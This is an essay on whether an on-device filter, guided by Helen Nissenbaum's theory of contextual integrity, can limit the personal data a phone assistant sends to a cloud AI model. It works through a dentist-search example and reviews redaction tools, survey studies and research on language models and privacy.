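# Contextual integrity and task-scoped disclosure: whether an on-device filter can apply privacy norms to what a cloud AI model receives

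## What leaves the device when a task is handed to a cloud model

A hybrid AI assistant uses a small language model on the user's phone or laptop and a much larger one in a data centre, often run by another company. The larger model takes over the parts of a task that are too hard for the small one. Personal information goes along with those parts. For example, a restaurant search may include the guests' allergies, and a search for a doctor may include the patient's symptoms. To limit this, researchers have built filters that screen each message before it leaves the device. Some of these filters are based on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy consists in the appropriate flow of information. They turn the theory into a rule that the cloud model should receive only what its part of the task requires.

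### Two models and what passes between them

Devices hand tasks to cloud models because the models that do this work best are too big for a phone. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters completed 73 percent of its tasks as a local agent. Large cloud models succeed far more often, and the Gemma model's weights alone take up about 6 gigabytes of memory even when compressed.

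Commercial products already follow the pattern. In June 2026 Apple described a family of five models for its devices and services. Two run on the device, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and three run on servers, where the strongest handles complex reasoning and the use of other software. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, judged these models to be well behind the best from the American labs. He thought Siri's advantage was being built into the phone, with stored information about the owner and the ability to fetch data from the owner's apps. So the model with access to the data is the weaker one, and the stronger models elsewhere have no information about the user until someone provides it.

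A designer can avoid the exposure by keeping everything local, but, as *PlanTwin* (2026) points out, this gives up the planning ability of frontier models. Another option is to have the cloud model write a program from the user's prompt and run it on the device, so that the stored data never leaves. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* also examines this design and finds that it fails wherever the task requires interpreting the data. In those cases, a small local model can answer single questions inside the program. This approach is promising, but it suits tasks whose materials are already on the device better than tasks that require finding information elsewhere.

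For the hybrid arrangement proper, Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVSCOPE*, supply a useful vocabulary. The *local controller* is the trusted program on the device, together with its small model. It plans the task, runs tools and makes routine decisions. When it reaches something beyond its ability, it hands a *delegated subtask* to the *cloud model*. It also keeps a *working state*, which has two parts: a profile (name, address, insurance, payment details, lasting preferences) and a history of earlier tasks, with the outputs of tools, documents the controller fetched, past decisions and preferences it inferred. The *payload* is everything the controller sends to the cloud model in one delegation. Seeam and colleagues write its construction as a function,

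P = Pack(r, τ, W),

where r is the user's request, τ the delegated subtask and W the working state. Pack stands for whatever procedure the controller uses to assemble its message. It aims at getting the task done, so it tends to draw in anything that looks useful. And W grows. Each finished task leaves its results behind, which gives the next call to Pack more to draw on.

The cloud model has no access to the device and receives only the payload, so controlling the payload controls what information the model gets directly from the device. An on-device filter is attractive because it can do this without the cloud provider's cooperation.

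In *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes an assistant that has to arrange a business dinner for six. The task requires knowing who is in town and that one guest, Mike, is badly allergic to Sichuan peppercorn, and the assistant finds both in the user's messages. The same messages show that Mike is having an affair. The efficient way to finish the job is to upload "thirty detailed facts" about the guests to a stronger model and ask for a restaurant, which involves no attack or malfunction.

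A reader objected under the post that Siri's models have no access to the public internet, which would make the scenario wrong for Apple. The scenario still fits any assistant that can consult an outside model. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, a notice from December 2025, describes one way this happens. With the user's permission, the device sends OpenAI the request, any attachments, and details such as time zone, country and device type. If the user has no ChatGPT account, OpenAI must not train on the material and must not store it unless the law requires that. If the user has signed in, OpenAI may log it and may train on it. OpenAI's handling of the same data therefore depends on the user's account rather than on the task.

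Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a server system for its own models, is designed to use secure hardware to process a request without letting Apple or anyone else read or keep it. Green thinks such protection probably works against the company that runs the servers. It does not limit what an assistant then sends to a search engine or another firm's model. According to *PlanTwin*, protected hardware guards data during computation but does not determine how much the cloud model should receive.

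Seeam and colleagues assume what security researchers call an "honest but curious" provider, one that performs the subtask faithfully but can read everything it receives. They set aside hacked devices and malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails. This leaves the ordinary case, in which everything works as intended but the device sends more information than the subtask needs.

### Ana's dentist

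Suppose that Ana has a toothache and asks her phone to find her a dentist. Her local controller delegates one subtask to a cloud model, the search for suitable dentists, and keeps the rest for itself. It will rank the results and make the booking on the phone. Before the call it drafts a payload with seven *disclosure units*, pieces of information on which a filter can decide separately:

- her tooth pain, from the request itself
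- her home address, from her profile
- the name of her insurer, from her profile
- her insurance member number, from her profile
- her free times, from her calendar
- a calendar note that her mother has chemotherapy on Thursday, which came along when the controller looked up the free times
- the name of a dentist she left after a dispute, from the history of an earlier task

Ana mentioned only a tooth. The controller supplied the other six units, and the note about her mother came from a tool call made for another purpose. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the calendars, inboxes and databases an assistant uses as tools keep returning values that were not in the original request. A filter that checked only the user's own words would miss them.

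*Over-disclosure* means sending information the subtask does not need, or more detail than it needs. Seeam and colleagues describe three forms, and Ana's draft has all of them. The former dentist's name is residue of an earlier task. It was useful when she was dealing with the dispute, but the search doesn't need it because the phone can remove that dentist from the results itself. Her member number and her mother's chemotherapy are irrelevant details. A receptionist will want the number when Ana books, but it isn't needed to find practices. Her home address is excessive detail, since a neighbourhood or city would be enough for the search.

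Under the formal definition, a unit counts as over-disclosure if no version of it is necessary for the subtask, or if some version is necessary but the payload gives a more specific one. Residue and irrelevant details both meet the first condition. Residue has a separate name because it comes from another setting, where it was appropriate, and the amount of it available grows with every task the assistant completes.

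Seeam and colleagues do not count the cloud model learning that somebody wants a dentist, because no one can ask for a dentist without revealing it. Their definition also excludes what Ana's phone later enters in a booking form, where the recipient is a dental practice with its own needs.

The opposite error is *over-removal*, withholding something the subtask needs. If the phone sends no location, the cloud model can offer only general advice about toothache. A filter can easily avoid over-disclosure by sending nothing, so the difficulty is avoiding both errors in the same payload.

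### Why removing names and numbers does not solve it

The usual remedy is redaction by category, in which a program searches the text for personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses and account numbers, and masks what it finds. Such programs can be very good at finding the categories they are built to detect. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested four designs on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 personal details. One that relied on fixed text patterns caught 88.9 percent of the details but missed all 100 referees' names, because an unlisted name has no fixed pattern to match. The three designs that added a trained name detector caught all 900 and took 13 to 38 milliseconds per résumé. The team had to write an exception to stop the name detector from masking the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

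Those résumés all followed one template and drew on a short list of names, so the perfect score overstates how well the tools work. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) used 200 documents, most of them based on real ones, and a scoring scale where 1 is perfect. The best compact redaction model scored 0.58, and large frontier models with tools reached 0.71.

Better detection would narrow that gap but wouldn't fix the main problem, which is the list of categories. One of the models that scored 0.58 was Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in 2026. It has 1.5 billion parameters, half as many as Apple's smaller on-device model, and it marks eight kinds of text: private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. A filter that applied those categories literally to Ana's payload would correctly remove her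 member number. It would also remove her former dentist's name and her whole address, including the city, which the search depends on. It would probably remove the dates from her free times. It would leave in "tooth pain", the insurer's name and the most sensitive fact in the payload, which is that her mother, who took no part in the request, is having chemotherapy, though it might remove the word "Thursday".

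No product can rely only on a list of information types to decide what to remove. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) give the example of a user who mentions a peanut allergy. The allergy has to stay in the message if the user wants snacks for a hike, but it should come out if the user wants a Python script for renaming files. The allergy is worded identically in both messages, so no rule about types of information can get both right. Seeam and colleagues show that a name can be indispensable, since a request to order two cakes from Alice's Bakery makes no sense once a filter has removed "Alice". Brynjólfsson and colleagues contrast a phone number in a public directory with one in a medical record.

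The two errors also appeared together when Seeam and colleagues used Presidio, Microsoft's widely used redaction tool, to filter what a cloud model received in 100 medical-booking tasks. The average share of stored personal facts that reached the cloud fell from 9.5 to 4.9 percent, so about half of the leakage remained. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cloud model, the share of tasks that ended in a usable answer fell from 89 to 63 percent.

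Yuan and colleagues use a cleverer kind of masking that replaces each sensitive value with a label for its role. If a task involves a bank balance and a rent, the cloud model receives only BALANCE and RENT and works out that one should be subtracted from the other. The device then does the arithmetic. This works when the cloud model can do its part without the values. It does little for Ana, because a model needs an actual location to look for dentists nearby. For her, the filter has to judge which details the search requires and how precise they must be.

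### The claim in five premises

A *governor* is an on-device filter that decides whether to send each unit, withhold it, or make it less specific. It follows *task-scoped disclosure*, the rule that a unit goes to the cloud model only if the delegated subtask needs it, and then in the least specific form that suffices. Huang and colleagues say that a piece of text should reach the remote model if and only if that model needs it to give effective help, and they present this as a working version of contextual integrity. In a privacy statement of September 2026, Apple similarly describes its system as designed to identify "the data necessary to provide to a generative model", but the statement does not explain how the system determines what is necessary.

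Deriving privacy norms from the subtask is attractive because social norms about privacy are numerous, vague and disputed, while a subtask is a short piece of text that the controller has just written. If the subtask fixes the norms well enough for a machine to apply them, the hard social problem becomes a manageable one of interpreting text. That claim rests on five premises, all of which must hold. For example, the governor would fail if need were the wrong norm, even if it always judged need correctly, or if the phone could not apply the right norm.

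1. **The subtask settles the facts of the flow.** Any judgement about whether information flows appropriately depends on facts about the flow, such as who receives the information, whom it concerns and on what terms it passes. According to this premise, "find dentists for Ana" supplies those facts, or supplies enough of them.

2. **Need for the subtask is the right norm.** If the search needs the name of Ana's insurer, then sending it is appropriate. If the search has no use for her mother's chemotherapy, then sending that is inappropriate. The premise covers both directions, and it makes need the deciding consideration in each.

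3. **A device can apply that norm reliably.** The small model on Ana's phone has to sort the seven units correctly and choose a suitable level of detail for each one it sends. It has to do so within seconds and before the cloud model has replied, and it has to manage the same for requests that its designers never foresaw.

4. **Decisions on single units add up to an appropriate payload.** The governor rules on the neighbourhood, the insurer and the toothache one at a time. The cloud provider receives them together, and may receive further payloads from Ana next week. The premise is that if each unit is in order, the whole is in order as well.

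5. **The encoded norm is legitimate.** Somebody chose the rule, whether a phone maker, a research group or the people who labelled the training examples. The premise is that they had the standing to choose it, and that the people whose information it governs, Ana's mother among them, have good reason to accept it.

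## Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity

Most of these premises depend on what makes a flow of information appropriate, and the filters' designers take their answer from Nissenbaum's theory. According to *Trojan Horse*, a 2025 academic article, it may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science. Nissenbaum developed and revised it over about fifteen years.

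### Privacy in public

The theory began with a puzzle about surveillance in public places. A loyalty card records what a shopper buys, and a street camera films whoever walks past. Many people object to such practices, even though nobody has entered their home or read their mail. Nissenbaum (1998) called this the problem of "privacy in public". In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that the prominent theories of privacy handled this problem badly and proposed contextual integrity instead.

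Shmatikov's lecture slides on the 2004 article, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list the three principles that guided American law: restraining government agents, restricting access to sensitive information, and keeping intruders out of private places. A supermarket that logs bread purchases when a shopper uses a card violates none of them. The philosophical definitions that Shmatikov quotes also have trouble with this case. Charles Fried defined privacy as control over information about ourselves, but the shopper chose to use the card. Ruth Gavison defined it as a limit on other people's access to a person, but everyone in the queue could already see the bread.

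Nissenbaum built her alternative on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* that a society consists of separate spheres, each with its own principle for distributing its goods. Medical care should go to the sick, and good grades to good work. Injustice arises when people use success in one sphere to get the goods of another, as when a donor's son gets a degree he did not earn, and Walzer called such dominance tyranny. Nissenbaum applied the idea to information. What a patient tells a doctor falls under the rules of medicine, and a firm that moves it into the marketplace ignores those rules. She concluded that public surveillance can amount to injustice "and even tyranny".

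The 2004 article describes two kinds of norm. *Norms of appropriateness* determine what people may or must reveal in a given setting, and *norms of distribution* determine whether that information may be shared further. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives friendship as an example. Friends may tell each other about their politics, their moods and even their sexual history, but the listener must not pass it on, so norms of appropriateness are loose between friends while norms of distribution are strict. A breach of either kind violates contextual integrity. Every part of life has such norms, so they still apply in public. Zimmer notes that even in Times Square it is inappropriate to ask a stranger's name.

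Nissenbaum later merged the two kinds of norm into one. Her short 2007 essay, *Privacy in Context*, explains that she had given appropriateness its own norm because the type of information stands out so much when people feel violated. Attempts to formalize the theory then showed that the type of information and the terms of its distribution play equivalent parts, as variables in a single norm. Her 2010 book, also titled *Privacy in Context*, therefore has one kind of norm with three variables: the actors, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) has five variables because it lists the actors separately as sender, recipient and subject. It also arranges the theory as four theses, each building on the one before, so a reader can accept the first and reject the rest.

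### Appropriate flow and the norms of a context

The first thesis is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. Nissenbaum chose the neutral word "flow" because "share", "collect" and "disclose" all carry assumptions that a theory should state openly. She does not presume that information should stay where it is, so she rejects both secrecy and data minimization as definitions of privacy.

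Nissenbaum also has a strategic reason for not equating privacy with secrecy. If the two were the same, nearly every useful exchange would reduce privacy, and people would have to keep giving it up for security, health or convenience. On her account, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because that flow of information is appropriate.

The second thesis is that an information flow is appropriate when it conforms to the informational norms of its context, or at least does not contravene them. A *context* here is a social domain, such as health care, education or family life, with its own roles, activities, types of information, norms and purposes. Health care, for example, has physicians and patients, examinations and blood tests, symptoms and diagnoses. A context is distinct from the place where its activities happen, so a visitor who buys a sandwich in a hospital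 lobby is taking part in commerce rather than health care.

Nissenbaum (2015) argued in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* that the looser uses of "context" can do harm. In 2012 the Obama administration had proposed that companies use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers provide it. Companies and trade groups that commented on the proposal variously took "context" to mean a technical platform, an industry or a business model. Nissenbaum objected most to the business-model reading. A merchant reasonably needs a delivery address, but if the merchant's business model is the context, the merchant also decides which further uses of the address respect the context.

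A context gets its identity from its purposes. The 2007 essay gives the example of a visitor from space who describes a hospital's roles and routines to an audience back home but leaves out that the hospital exists to relieve illness. The audience could not understand the report. In 2019 Nissenbaum admitted that she had not emphasised purposes enough in earlier work, and wrote that they define "the very essence" of a context. Purposes are also the most disputed part of a context. People who agree that health care should cure disease still argue about whether prevention matters more, or whether a doctor may steer a patient's choices.

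The norms need not be laws, and nobody needs to have written them down or announced them. They can be strict or approximate. For example, colleagues do not ask each other about their salaries, but a landlord expects a tenant to give details of her finances, and the tenant loses no privacy by doing so. The theory contrasts with "notice and choice", the approach behind most website privacy policies, in which a company may do as it likes once it has informed users and given them a chance to refuse. Nissenbaum does not exclude such procedural requirements, but she holds that the flow of information itself must also be acceptable.

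### Five parameters

According to the third thesis, a complete informational norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle. The sender, recipient, and subject are identified by their roles, such as physician, employer, or friend. To judge a flow, an evaluator identifies all five elements and compares them with the norm.

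The comparison can expose changes that a simpler test misses. On an ordinary street, people can see who is looking at them. A camera removes that reciprocity, which changes the terms of the flow even though the information type and the subject may stay the same. Defenders of street cameras argue that anyone could already see the people being filmed, but this doesn't account for the lost reciprocity.

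Those terms are the *transmission principle*, the least familiar of the five parameters. Nissenbaum compares it to a sluicegate. When a mortgage applicant signs a waiver allowing a credit bureau to send the bank a report, the principle is the subject's consent. Under confidentiality, the recipient may not pass the information on. Reciprocity applies between friends, who exchange confidences, but not between patient and doctor. A court compels a witness to answer under oath, with or without the witness's consent. Police may need a warrant, which a judge grants only if they show probable cause. Nissenbaum also mentions desert; for example, a person may deserve to know whether a lover is HIV positive. Buying and selling information is also a transmission principle.

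Even consent takes several forms, since it may have to come from a parent or guardian. Nissenbaum paraphrases an American health privacy rule under which patients can see their own psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist approves. The patient is both the subject and the recipient of the information, but the psychiatrist decides whether they can have access.

Nissenbaum argues that defining privacy as control mistakes one part of the right to privacy for the whole. Control by the subject is an important transmission principle, but it is one of many, and it always applies to particular actors and particular information. Defining privacy by whether information is "sensitive" makes the same mistake with a different parameter, the type of information, and so does redacting by category.

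Handling five parameters at once is demanding, so Nissenbaum allows designers to fix some of them where the setting permits. In a hospital's access system, for example, the subject is nearly always a patient, and an app for use among friends might adopt the subject's consent as its only transmission principle. She warns that these shortcuts work only while the assumptions about the setting remain true. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with her on formal versions of the theory, urged her to add a sixth parameter, the *use* of information, which American health and finance rules often mention. By 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded", partly because a company can get around restrictions on a flow by buying the firm that holds the data.

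### One diagnosis, changed one parameter at a time

Suppose Ana's mother has cancer, and her family doctor sends the diagnosis to an oncologist in confidence. The subject is a patient, the sender her doctor, the recipient a specialist, the information type a diagnosis, and the transmission principle confidentiality. This flow is so ordinary in health care that few patients would think about it.

Suppose instead that the doctor sends the diagnosis, still in confidence, to the patient's employer. Only the recipient has changed, but the flow now breaks a norm that most patients would take for granted. The diagnosis is no more sensitive than before, and the employer may keep it secret, so it would be hard to explain what went wrong using a test based on sensitivity or secrecy.

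A change to another parameter can repair the flow to the employer:

- **Transmission principle.** She has signed a release because she wants shorter hours during treatment. Most people would accept this, although an employee who feared for her job might sign against her will.
- **Information type.** The doctor certifies that she is unfit for work until March and leaves out the reason. This is an ordinary sick note.
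- **Sender.** She tells her manager herself. In practice this brings a second change with it, because people who tell their own news usually do so willingly. Parameters that are independent in the theory often move together.

The subject, the person the information is about, matters as well. If she tells her manager in confidence about a colleague's cancer instead of her own, she breaches the colleague's privacy because the news isn't hers to tell, even though the sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle are all the same.

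### What survey respondents attend to

These verdicts rely on the reader's sense of what is normal. Nissenbaum and the business ethics scholar Kirsten Martin tested that sense in a series of surveys that began in 2015. They used *factorial vignettes*, short scenarios in which a computer varies several details at random. Respondents rate each scenario as a whole, and the researchers calculate how much each detail affected the ratings. This way, respondents don't have to explain their reasons, which people often do badly.

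The first two sets of surveys compared information usually considered private with information in public records. People were quite willing to share the "private" kind in the right circumstances, and they had nuanced expectations about the "public" kind. In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum reads the two large studies as evidence that people appreciate all five parameters and that they interpret a scenario in different ways when it leaves some of them out.

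The third set dealt with location data, and *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020) reports it in detail. In the main study, people from a nationally representative American panel each rated 30 scenarios on a slider from "Definitely Not OK" to "Definitely OK", scored from −100 to +100. After the researchers removed people who hardly moved the slider or kept pushing it to the ends, 1,398 respondents and about 42,000 ratings remained. In the simplest version, a recipient acquired location data from a source and used it to find out whether a person had been at a certain place. A second version added how long the tracking lasted, and a third added what the recipient inferred, such as whether a visitor to a liquor store had a drinking problem.

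The recipient affected the rating most. In the simplest version, replacing a commercial service such as Yelp with the FBI raised the rating by 46 points, and replacing it with a family member raised it by 34. Sharing with a data broker was rated no higher than sharing with Yelp, and sharing with an employer was rated slightly lower. Changing the source of the data, for example from social media posts to a fitness app, shifted the rating by at most 8 points. Changing the place from a restaurant to somewhere else shifted it by at most 14, and polling stations had the lowest ratings.

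The effect of these details also depended on the recipient. The FBI's average rating fell from close to zero in the simplest version to −36 when the scenarios stated the duration and the inference, while the average for commercial services stayed near −47 throughout. As the theory predicts, people may accept a recipient for one kind of information but reject it for another.

A pilot survey of 1,200 people varied the precision of the location in its scenarios. Scenarios that mentioned a city scored only 8 points higher than those that mentioned GPS coordinates. A governor that reduces Ana's address to her city makes this kind of change, but it cannot change the recipient, which can matter several times as much. The comparison is loose because the scenarios were about tracking people, not helping them find a dentist.

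The location study is good but incomplete evidence for the third thesis. Martin and Nissenbaum say they varied only some of the parameters, for practical reasons. They treated source and duration as transmission principles, and the subject was always an unspecified person. The pilot came closest to varying the subject. Some of its scenarios addressed the respondent as "you", and those scored about 8 points lower than scenarios about "a person".

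Respondents also differed from one another. After the researchers accounted for the scenarios' details, differences between people made up between a third and nearly half of the remaining variation, though some of this may only reflect how people use a slider. The surveys are therefore clearer evidence of which details affect judgements than of a single norm that everybody shares.

### When a norm deserves to hold

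Surveying people about their expectations doesn't establish whether those expectations are justified. Martin and Nissenbaum set that question aside. Under the fourth thesis, which addresses it, a norm's legitimacy depends on the interests of the people it affects, ethical and political values, and the purposes and values of the context.

Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of *entrenched norms*, the norms already settled in a context. If the Census Bureau gave its raw data to the immigration authorities, for example, the flow would break such a norm, and she would call it a violation on its face. She thinks a settled norm is usually a compromise that a society has already reached between many interests and purposes, so anyone who wants to change it should have to show that the new flow is better. The presumption must be open to defeat, because many new flows are highly beneficial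 and a theory that always upheld custom could describe norms but not judge them.

To defeat it, a challenger has to do better than the old norm on the same three grounds. If employers ask for access to job applicants' diagnoses, for example, an analyst first works out who gains and who loses. Employers could choose the people with the best health prospects, and sick applicants would lose work. The analyst then asks whether that distribution is fair and how it affects values such as autonomy and equal treatment. Arguments about privacy often end there, with each side weighing the interests differently.

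In the third step, Nissenbaum asks how the new flow would affect health care itself. Patients who fear that employers will learn their diagnoses may lie to their doctors, switch doctors, or avoid them altogether. Their own health suffers, and so may the health of anyone they infect. The employers' proposal thus undermines the purpose for which patients gave up the information, so the entrenched norm stands.

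The same reasoning can go against the patient's wishes. Preventing contagion is also a purpose of health care, and it can justify departing from confidentiality, so a doctor may have to report a communicable disease to public health officials even if the patient would rather keep it private. In politics, purposes explain why opposite norms can both be legitimate for the same type of information. Citizens vote in secret so that nobody can intimidate them and every vote counts equally, while legislators vote openly so that the people they represent can hold them to account.

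Nissenbaum herself raises an obvious objection to the presumption, which is that norms may have become entrenched because they suit the powerful. One of her examples of an informational norm, the convention that colleagues do not discuss their salaries, is a good candidate because it makes it harder for workers to find out that they are underpaid. She replies that her three-part evaluation is as likely as any to expose "the tyranny of convention". It may well do so in the salary case, since both the workers' interests and fairness count against the norm. But until someone carries out the evaluation, the presumption protects the unjust norm as firmly as a just one. Other critics argue that the three grounds are too indeterminate to settle hard cases.

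Another difficulty is that some flows have no old norm to compare them with. Nissenbaum noted in 2015 that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the flows in daily life. Courts and hospitals have many, while shopping malls and parties have few, and new technology creates flows that nobody could have had a norm about. The procedure in her 2010 book compared a new practice with the established one. By 2019 she had met so many practices without a reasonable precursor that she no longer required the comparison. An evaluator can describe the flow by its five parameters and then go straight to interests, values and purposes. Most adults know what to tell a dentist's receptionist about a toothache, but there is hardly any established custom for what Ana's phone should send to a language model about it, so an evaluation of that flow has to begin by filling in the five parameters.

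## What a delegated subtask settles about an information flow

Ana's local controller sends the cloud model one short instruction, "find dentists for Ana". The instruction settles few of the five parameters, although according to premise 1 it gives a governor all or enough of the facts it needs about each of the seven draft units. Some of the other parameters can come from the device maker or the stored data.

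### Sender and subject

Ana asked for a dentist, but her phone picked the seven units. The phone's maker wrote the procedure that picked them and chose the company that receives them. Ana, the phone or its maker could each count as the sender. The sender's role is what matters in Nissenbaum's theory, and these roles differ a good deal. A patient who calls a dental practice speaks for herself, and a secretary who calls on her behalf owes her loyalty and discretion. An assistant program resembles the secretary, except that a secretary usually works for the person she is calling for, while the program's maker may have a contract with the company that receives the units.

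*Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) points out that researchers often name a language-model agent as the sender without giving it a role in any social context. The problem came up again at a June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, where Nissenbaum, Shvartzshnaider and Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University opened a discussion of AI agents. According to *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026), participants thought the word "agent" could obscure who is acting and for whose benefit. Users who picture the software as a person working for them may overestimate their own control and overlook the company's commercial interests. Participants also said that agents complicate the usual understanding of senders, receivers, permissions and accountability, and they left the assignment of roles for further research.

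If a subtask identifies the sender only vaguely, the harm may be limited. In Martin and Nissenbaum's location surveys, the source of the data affected ratings much less than the recipient did, although the sources were things like fitness apps rather than people in roles.

The subject is harder to settle because the instruction mentions only Ana. A program that reads it would naturally take her to be the subject of everything in the payload. That is correct for her toothache, insurer, member number and free times, but the chemotherapy note is about her mother, and the record of the dispute is partly about her former dentist. Ana's request may count as permission to use her own information, but it can't count as permission to use theirs, because neither of them delegated anything.

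A governor that sends only what the search needs would withhold both items, so the mistake about the subject would do no harm. It matters when a subtask needs someone else's information. Suppose Ana asks her phone to find a taxi firm that will take a frail passenger home from chemotherapy on Thursday. The cloud model needs to know about the treatment, or at least the frailty. If the passenger is Ana's parent, most people would probably accept this disclosure, because grown children often arrange such things for sick parents. If the passenger were a colleague who had told Ana about the treatment in confidence, the same request would break that confidence.

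The two cases differ in Ana's relationship to the patient and in the terms on which she learned of the illness. A governor could use both facts only if the working state recorded them with the diagnosis. Green's business dinner raises the same difficulty, since the restaurant search must account for Mike's allergy and Mike has not agreed to its disclosure.

### The cloud model as recipient

The cloud model could be a tool, a service provider or an adviser, and different norms would apply to each. People don't think of entering their salary into a pocket calculator as disclosing it. A cloud model is a tool in that sense only if no person or company can read what goes into it, but Seeam and colleagues assume the provider can read everything.

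The telephone offers a precedent for service providers. Nissenbaum recounts that it placed phone companies, human operators and later automatic switches between the two speakers. American law came to allow a phone company's staff to intercept or use a conversation only where running the service or protecting the company's property required it. The law permits random monitoring only for quality checks. Nissenbaum calls this "a brilliant compromise", because a laxer rule might have discouraged people from discussing politics, business plans or intimate matters by phone. The comparison with a cloud model is imperfect because a phone company can connect a call without understanding it, while a model has to process the content of a request to answer it. A rule that allowed whatever access the service requires would therefore allow a model provider much more access than a phone company.

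If Ana's phone describes her pain to the cloud model and asks how urgently she should see someone, the model resembles an adviser and does some of the work of a dentist's receptionist. The receptionist asks similar questions to arrange patients' care, and she works for a practice that owes them confidentiality. The model doesn't hold that position, so it doesn't take on the receptionist's role just by receiving the same information.

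Nissenbaum thinks all app developers have some basic obligations, and that further ones depend on the app's social function, so Fitbit should treat its data differently from Uber. Similarly, doctors owe their patients confidentiality on the phone as much as in person. By this reasoning, a company whose model answers questions about toothache ought to follow the norms of health care while it does so. This is a persuasive account of what the company owes Ana, but her phone cannot use it to predict what the company will do, since the same model may answer a question about restaurants a moment later under the same terms of service.

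Google used Gmail data to start a social network called Buzz, and users were outraged. Nissenbaum attributes the mistake to Google's failure to recognise that people use email in many separate social contexts. People use a general-purpose model in at least as many. The subtask helps because it indicates which social function the model is performing in that call. Whether the recipient accepts the duties that go with that function still depends on the company.

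### Whether a task is a context

The information type is harder for a subtask to settle than it looks, because in Nissenbaum's theory types come from social contexts, and only a few, such as names and addresses, belong to many contexts. The phone files the note about Ana's mother as a calendar entry, while the hospital would class it as a treatment and Ana as family news. The engineers who built the working state chose its categories for storage and retrieval. Nissenbaum would give much of the work of defining types to people who know the domain, such as clinicians or teachers, because they understand its roles and information types better than privacy experts do.

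A governor therefore has to know the context before it can choose the right categories. Many designers treat the task as the context. In a 2015 article, Nissenbaum explains what can go wrong with looser readings of "context". If a technical platform is the context, then whatever the technology allows is acceptable. For instance, when users gained ways to delete tracking cookies, companies turned to substitutes such as browser fingerprinting, and on this reading nobody would have grounds to object. Treating an industry as the context is somewhat better, since the whole industry can agree on standards that bind its members. But the leading firms may write those standards to suit themselves, and she thinks the risk is greatest in the information industry. She defends treating the social domain as the context because its purposes and values do not come from whoever wants the data.

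Unlike a social domain, a task brings no roles, values or settled norms of its own, though it does have an activity and a purpose. It also shares the main weakness of the business-model reading, which is that an interested party can define it. Nissenbaum makes this criticism of data-protection rules that limit collection to a specified purpose. Whoever specifies the purpose also determines what is necessary, which the legal scholar Fred Cate regards as a glaring loophole.

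In Ana's case, the controller writes the subtask. "Find dentists near Ana" calls for a location, while "Find the dentist who best suits Ana's health, budget and past experience" would justify sending most of her profile. Both are fair readings of what she asked for. A social domain is harder to broaden in this way, because a program that rewords a request does not change the norms about who may hear a diagnosis.

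Tasks can also cross domains. Green's dinner belongs to business, but it also involves what the host knows about the guests through friendship, and Mike's allergy is health information. The task can help a governor find the relevant domains, as "dentist" certainly points to health care, but the norms have to come from those domains.

### Nine studies measured against the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found the same substitution in much of the research applying contextual integrity to language models. They compared nine studies with Nissenbaum's four theses: that privacy is appropriate flow, that appropriate flows conform to contextual norms, that five parameters define a flow, and that norms need a separate ethical evaluation.

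They group five of the studies under chatbots. Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) tested models' responses to short scenarios. Fan and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could judge compliance with laws such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Ngong and colleagues (2024) rephrased users' prompts to remove inappropriate details. Hartmann and colleagues (2024) had a local model consult a remote one without passing on identifying information.

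The other four concern agents that carry out tasks such as writing emails and filling in forms. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) restricted an agent to information relevant to its task, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2024) gave agents "information flow cards" to help them judge whether to share something. Shao and colleagues (2024) and Cheng and colleagues (2024) built benchmarks.

| Study | What it treated as the context | What it used in place of norms | Theses met |
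|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | A scenario made of an information type, an actor and a use | Survey answers | None |
| Fan and colleagues | The setting defined in a statute | Statutes | Third |
| Li and colleagues | The setting described in legal documents | HIPAA | Third |
| Ngong and colleagues | A category of user task | General directives, such as sharing what helps the task | Third |
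| Hartmann and colleagues | A local model with sensitive data that queries a remote one | A measure of leaked names and similar details | None |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | The agent's exchange with a third party | Directives set by the user | Third |
| Ghalebikesabi and colleagues | How regulation might treat a type of information | Ratings by eight annotators | Third |
| Shao and colleagues | No explicit definition | Regulations and crowdsourced answers | Third |
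| Cheng and colleagues | A domain, an intention and details of the interaction | Ratings by some of the authors | First and third |

Eight of the studies fail the first thesis because they redefine privacy as something else, such as data minimization, legal compliance or keeping private facts from leaking. Only Cheng and colleagues asked whether a flow was appropriate. All nine fail the second thesis. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu consider laws a poor substitute for norms because an act can be lawful and still violate someone's privacy, as when a passenger photographs a stranger on a train. They accept surveys and annotators' ratings as a starting point for finding norms, but not as the norms themselves. Seven studies meet the third thesis. Of the other two, Mireshghallah and colleagues used only three of the parameters, and Hartmann and colleagues did not mention them. None of the nine attempts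 the ethical evaluation that the fourth thesis requires, and three deliberately set the question aside.

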